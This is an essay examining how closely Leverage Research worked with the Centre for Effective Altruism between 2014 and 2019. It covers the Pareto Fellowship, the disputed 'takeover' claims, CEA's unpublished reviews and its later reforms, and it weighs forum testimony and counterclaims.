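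It is less clear what people could have foreseen in 2014. The 2014 visitor already saw reasons for caution, but conference guests would have had little chance to notice them. In the thread under *Leverage Research*, a former student volunteer for Leverage's network THINK remembered Leverage as professional and thoughtful, though attached to an odd theory of psychology.

A more plausible version of the argument does not depend on recruits from the Summits. Hosting them gave Leverage standing in the movement, and people who trusted the movement may have trusted Leverage more readily. The gap of several years does not rule this out, because a reputation can outlast the event that earned it. But there is little evidence that it happened. James Dama, who moved to California to join Leverage in 2017, told Laurenson that meeting a well-connected Silicon Valley funder at a workshop had persuaded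 him that Leverage had serious backing. One commenter in the EA Forum thread believed that by 2018 most effective altruists already thought Leverage "quite culty and ineffective", which would mean that the goodwill from the Summits had largely worn off.

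## How close Leverage came to CEA and what CEA should have done

Leverage kept working with CEA for about three years after handing over the Summits, and the sharpest criticism of CEA concerns those years. The argument depends on what counts as collaboration, takeover and disavowal. The two organisations collaborated if they knowingly worked on something together. Leverage took over CEA if people acting on Leverage's behalf gained control of CEA's decisions. CEA disavowed Leverage if it publicly withdrew its support and said why; quietly ceasing to work with Leverage does not count.

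### Shared staff and buildings

Nobody disputes that Leverage and CEA worked together. Leverage helped with the early EA Globals, provided work space that CEA used for the conference and for a team retreat, and had a table at the EA Global careers fair several times. CEA adds that a few people worked on projects for both organisations at once, and that none of them still works for CEA.

Oliver Habryka, who worked at CEA in its early years, remembers a larger overlap. He wrote on the EA Forum that "many Leverage members worked at CEA at the time" (Habryka, in *All of Habryka [Deactivated]'s Comments + Replies*). "Many" and "a few" may describe the same people, since CEA was small and neither side gives a number. Habryka himself interned at Leverage and says that he arguably worked there while CEA employed him. He later became one of Leverage's harshest critics, so having worked for both organisations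 is weak evidence of whose side a person was on.

### The Pareto Fellowship

The project that drew the most complaints was the Pareto Fellowship, a CEA programme in the summer of 2016 for promising students and people early in their careers. Two of CEA's American staff ran it. A commenter on LessWrong remembered about 20 fellows, most of undergraduate age, who lived in Leverage's building for about three months, took courses, and then applied what they had learned to a project with a mentor. The courses included shortened versions of workshops by CFAR and 80,000 Hours, but most of the training was based on Leverage's ideas. Some teachers came from Leverage and others were CEA staff close to it.

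A former fellow wrote in 2021 that some of the group, and maybe most, did not know Leverage was involved until they arrived and found out where they would be staying. The fellow also thought the programme had included a good deal of social and psychological experimentation without anyone's informed consent.

CEA concedes much of the first complaint. It says that Leverage and Paradigm provided the location and a significant amount of the programming, that the fellowship differed somewhat from what applicants had been told to expect, and that this made some participants uncomfortable. It attributes the difference partly to tensions between parts of CEA. It also says that participants generally rated the Leverage content well on their feedback forms. That is believable, and the LessWrong commenter also thought most fellows had found the summer useful in some ways and "weird and sketchy" in others.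 But good ratings don't resolve the complaint about consent, because someone can enjoy a course and still object that they would not have applied had they known who was teaching it.

The LessWrong commenter said that several fellows went on to work for Leverage, and thought the fellowship had felt a bit like a recruiting drive. The pseudonymous 2018 critique *Leverage Research* went further, citing an attendee who said that Leverage staff had secretly discussed the fellows on Slack, with a separate channel for each. Hesketh-Rowe, who had accepted a job at Leverage but not yet started, replied to a question about this on 22 September 2019. She said that staff did discuss possible hires on Slack, and also discussed people at workshops, usually to coordinate their training, so a possible hire who attended a workshop might come up in both contexts. She was describing Leverage's general practice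 and did not say what had happened during the fellowship.

The interviews also caused trouble. By one critic's count, nearly 500 people were interviewed, and two of them described the experience anonymously in the thread under *Leverage Research*. The first, writing on 3 August 2018 from notes made straight after the call, said that the interviewers began by asking what the applicant would do if Peter Singer had a great argument for something effective but socially unacceptable, without saying what the argument was. They then spent about 25 minutes teaching belief reporting, Leverage's introspective method, and had the applicant try it. For perhaps another half hour, they asked the applicant to say aloud, without stopping to think, what they intuitively expected to happen to humanity. The interview then ended without follow-up questions. The applicant felt "humiliated and manipulated".

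On 6 August, the second applicant confirmed the trial of belief reporting and objected that the interviewers were asking for a great deal of vulnerability and trust from someone who was trying to impress them in a professional setting. The two accounts agree, but they are too few to show how most of the interviews went. CEA now accepts that some applicants found the process unprofessional and deeply uncomfortable.

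CEA says that its leaders gave little oversight to staff in the United States and should have stepped in sooner. When CEA was raising money at the end of 2016, a member of the movement mentioned rumours about unprofessional conduct in the fellowship. CEA staff replied more than once that a detailed review was coming, but CEA never published one. It now says that it was wrong to promise the review and wrong not to deliver it, and that too much time has passed for a review to be worth the effort.

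The missing review may be the most harmful failure in this story because it was due in early 2017, when Leverage was still recruiting and the period that Zoe Curzi later described was only beginning. People would have learned from a candid report how Leverage's methods felt to outsiders, and that CEA had lost track of its own programme. Instead, the public learned about the interviews from anonymous comments a year and a half later.

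### The 2018 Summit

Those comments appeared just before CEA and Leverage's circle worked together again. In August 2018 Leverage's sister organisation, Paradigm Academy, incubated a new event under the old name, EA Summit. CEA says it was a sponsor. Three CEA staff attended, and one, Kerry Vaughan, gave the keynote. Tara MacAulay, who had stepped down as CEA's chief executive less than a year earlier, personally helped fund the event.

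Some people in the movement were worried or confused about how Leverage and effective altruism were now related. Vaughan promised to explain this soon in a separate post. The post was never published, and the only explanation was that "we decided not to work on this post at this time."

Within two years, CEA therefore failed to write two accounts it had promised, and readers lost what both would have said about its ties to Leverage. The cause may have been disorganisation rather than concealment, because CEA has a long record of missing commitments that had nothing to do with Leverage. For example, it did not open grant rounds when it had said it would, and it never launched a promised online platform for local groups.

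### Whether Leverage took over CEA

Habryka has made the strongest claim about 2018, writing that Leverage had at some point "approximately succeeded at a corporate takeover of CEA" by placing both CEA's chief executive and its second-in-command. He added that Leverage was not peripheral to effective altruism, only covert about its role. In his comments on Laurenson's article, he used the weaker phrase "trying to take over CEA".

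That chief executive was Hesketh-Rowe, and the deputy appears to have been Vaughan, who also later worked for Leverage. According to a commenter on the EA Forum, both have denied being involved with Leverage before they left CEA. Vaughan has also joked that "secret Leverage spy stories" made his life seem more exciting than it was.

Hesketh-Rowe's 2019 comments partly support the denial. In the thread under *Leverage Research*, she said that she had left CEA, spent the summer working out what to do next, and chosen Leverage after at least five months of discussion and research. This included a formal interview and a part-time trial project lasting a couple of months. Leverage would hardly have needed to try out someone who was already its agent. But she also said that she had dealt directly with Leverage and Paradigm before she joined, and had found their introspection techniques extremely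 useful. Whether that counts as being "involved" depends on how the word is used, and the account is her own.

Another commenter, who works at CEA, thought the claim of a takeover was false and that "something closer to the inverse is true". The employee believed that people already committed to effective altruism and CEA had also become interested in Leverage, and that Leverage had not sent anyone. The employee stressed that this was a personal impression from talking to people on both sides, and acknowledged that Habryka had been there at the time. After some discussion, the employee suggested that the two of them might agree to call it an unsuccessful takeover, and someone else proposed "year-long takeover".

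The end of Leverage's influence at CEA is easier to date. In the EA Forum thread *podcast with oli habryka on lesswrong lightcone*, a commenter named Jonas wrote that CEA's board and advisers had failed to stop Leverage from gaining a lot of influence until they intervened in December 2018. Jonas believed they would not have endorsed what was happening if they had fully understood it. The date fits CEA's chronology, in which Max Dalton became interim executive director in January 2019. Habryka says in the same thread that a trustee, Nick Beckstead, became much more active and eventually dismissed a number of people, largely on his own initiative.

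Leverage never controlled CEA's board, which had final authority, so it did not take over CEA in the sense of gaining lasting control. For about a year, however, two people sympathetic to Leverage were in a position to take over in the looser sense of running the organisation day to day. CEA had five chief executives or executive directors between 2016 and 2019 and admits that its board did not always give new leaders enough guidance, so the trustees could easily have missed a change of allegiance among CEA's leaders.

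The remaining question is whom the two were acting for. Habryka's word "placing" implies that Leverage brought about their appointments, but his statement does not explain how. He was close to events, which makes his account more credible, but he has had to correct some of his memories of CEA. After a conversation with William MacAskill, he wrote in *podcast with oli habryka on lesswrong lightcone* that many decisions he had blamed on MacAulay and Vaughan had been MacAskill's. He stood by most of what he had said, but he had been wrong about who was behind particular decisions at CEA, and the claim of a takeover is also about who was behind decisions there.

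CEA's board could probably settle much of this by publishing its reasons for intervening. One commenter understood that the trustees thought Hesketh-Rowe was acting for Leverage, but was not sure that the board had ever confirmed this. It would also help to know who proposed the two appointments, when each person first took pay or instructions from Leverage, and whether either passed on confidential information. The strongest evidence would be a decision that helped Leverage but harmed CEA. Support for the 2018 Summit isn't strong evidence, because a leader who sincerely thought Leverage was good for the movement would have supported it too. The public evidence shows that CEA had leaders who were sympathetic to Leverage, but not that they were working for it.

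### What CEA admitted, and when

When Curzi's essay appeared in October 2021, CEA's public list of its mistakes already included the Pareto Fellowship. In that entry, CEA said that it had sponsored the programme, that two of its staff had run it, and that senior management had not supervised it enough, but it did not mention Leverage.

Readers on LessWrong noticed the omission, and one asked whether it meant that CEA did not regard Leverage's part in the fellowship as a mistake. A CEA representative, who had already apologised there to participants and applicants, replied that an update was coming. Another commenter accused CEA of hiding the connection, and a reader who emailed CEA about it got a link to the same reply. CEA published the update in 2022, about six years after the fellowship.

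One commenter in the same discussion offered a charitable explanation for CEA's silence. If CEA's staff suspected that Leverage was dangerous but had no evidence they could share, crediting it for the Summits would have sounded like an endorsement and might have drawn more people in. An open accusation would have needed proof, so saying nothing could have seemed responsible. Another commenter replied that this was only part of the explanation, and that CEA had also thought Leverage looked bad and had stretched the truth to avoid the association.

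The charitable explanation is more convincing for a talk on the movement's history than for the old entry on the fellowship in CEA's list of mistakes, which exists to tell people what went wrong. Naming Leverage there would have shown former fellows that CEA understood their complaint, without advertising Leverage to anyone.

A commenter on the page of Habryka's comments alleged that CEA once released an EA Global photograph in which someone had edited out the text on a "Leverage Research" sign. The commenter linked to both versions, but only assumed that the motive was to bury the association. Leverage had its own old website removed from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Hesketh-Rowe said in the thread under *Leverage Research* that people had been using old documents to feed conspiracy theories, and called the removal a mistake because it had fed those theories further.

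In the current text, CEA is much franker about the facts. It names Leverage's part in the fellowship and lists the other joint projects, including the table at the careers fair. It is much more reserved in its judgements. It counts the poor supervision, the interviews and the undelivered review as failings, but puts its relationship with Leverage under "background". It doesn't say that working with Leverage was a mistake, or that anything was wrong with Leverage. It attributes the end of the relationship to disagreement among its staff and changes of leadership. It lists the rapid turnover of chief executives as a separate problem and doesn't mention the allegation of a takeover. CEA has disclosed its history with Leverage, but it has not disavowed Leverage in the sense defined above.

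### Whether CEA should have said more

One participant in a later EA Forum debate thought CEA had nothing left to do, because effective altruists and rationalists had both pushed Leverage out before the events Curzi described and could not have disowned it more thoroughly. A critic replied that this was demonstrably false, since in August 2018, in the middle of Curzi's time at Leverage, CEA was sponsoring and speaking at an event that Paradigm had incubated. The critic blamed CEA only for failing to put more distance between Leverage and the movement, not for what went on inside Leverage.

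The critic is right about the dates, but the best reply is that CEA was hardly a single actor in those years. A third participant in the debate recalled that many effective altruists had been suspicious of Leverage from its founding, and described the early cooperation as an uncomfortable alliance. CEA was weak for much of the period, and at times probably had fewer employees than Leverage. A few people who were unusually favourable to Leverage then held power at CEA for about a year around 2018, and the cooperation largely stopped once they left. In a March 2025 comment in *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, a running thread on the EA Forum, Gooen (2020) made a similar point about CEA in general, writing that it has very limited power of its own and has been through many changes of management.

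This explains much of CEA's inaction in 2018, when the people who would have had to write a warning about Leverage thought well of it. It explains less of the inaction over the next three years, when CEA had stable leadership that had already decided not to work with Leverage again. Weakness is also a poor excuse for not reporting what had happened in CEA's own fellowship. Investigating Leverage would have taken staff, access and perhaps lawyers, but CEA needed none of these to report on the fellowship.

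CEA had reasons not to go much further than that. In 2018 it could not have known what Curzi would write in 2021. A sweeping condemnation would also have implicated people who had done nothing wrong. Ozzie Gooen had met about 15 of the 60 or more people who had worked at Leverage in some capacity. In September 2019 he wrote in the thread under *Leverage Research* that they often seemed like typical effective altruists or rationalists, and that he did not want them to feel isolated from the rest of the community. Isolation could also have made it harder for an unhappy member to leave. On balance, CEA owed the movement a prompt and complete account of its own dealings with Leverage, including why it ended them, but it did not owe anyone a verdict on whether Leverage was a cult.

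### Proposed remedies and CEA's reforms

Several people in the thread under *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* wanted the movement to evaluate its organisations in public. One of them argued that insiders often know which groups have a poor reputation, and that public ratings would share this knowledge with newcomers, to whom almost any organisation can seem exciting.

Finding someone to do the rating would be difficult. Grantmakers have the relevant information but very little time. If they published their reasons for turning applicants down, fewer people would apply and many would complain. Someone suggested making publication optional, but a former guest manager of one of the movement's funds doubted that even applicants who agreed to it would stay content once the criticism was public. A supporter of publication answered that people who run a struggling project are no better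 off when insiders quietly shun it. Leverage would have been hard for anyone to evaluate, since it kept much of its research secret. But even a rating of "we cannot tell what this group does" would have been useful to a student in 2016.

Another proposal was to read out a warning at the start of every public event that newcomers attend. It would describe patterns of abuse, such as a founder asking for free programming work and promising to donate to charity in return, without naming anyone. This would be easy to do and might help somebody who meets a seemingly trustworthy stranger at a meetup. It would not have helped the Pareto fellows, because they had applied to an official CEA programme. Somebody at CFAR doubted that anyone was putting in the effort needed to safeguard a community of many hundreds, or that people agreed on which safeguards were good ideas.

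Other commenters have asked for an independent history. One wanted a decent journalist to write it, and another suggested applying to the EA Infrastructure Fund for a grant of $1,000 or more. The CEA employee who rejected the word "takeover" also thought that transparent documentation was important. Laurenson's article says little about CEA, so it does not meet this need. A commenter under *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research* offered to spend an hour or two compiling a list of everyone who had worked at CEA, CFAR and MIRI. That list would be a modest start, and if it included dates and Leverage staff, it would show who had moved between the organisations and when.

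CEA's reforms are mostly internal. CEA says it held its first in-depth search for an executive director in 2019, with the trustees involved throughout, and confirmed Dalton that October. A designated trustee now meets the director regularly and reviews their performance twice a year. In response to a concern about one of the staff who led the fellowship, CEA has strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and expects staff to speak up about possible problems with power over others. It also uses a standard assessment process for jobs and grants, designed to be more comfortable for applicants.

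The reforms, as CEA describes them, match the failures fairly well. Whichever side is right about 2018, a board that pays regular attention would be more likely to notice a chief executive with divided loyalties. A standard assessment should prevent another half hour of unguided talk about the future of humanity. The fellows' main complaint was that nobody told them Leverage was involved, but CEA does not report any rule requiring it to tell applicants when an outside group will house or teach them. CEA now by default keeps timelines to itself until it is reasonably confident of meeting them. This should mean fewer broken promises like the one about the Pareto review, but it may not lead CEA to publish more reviews.
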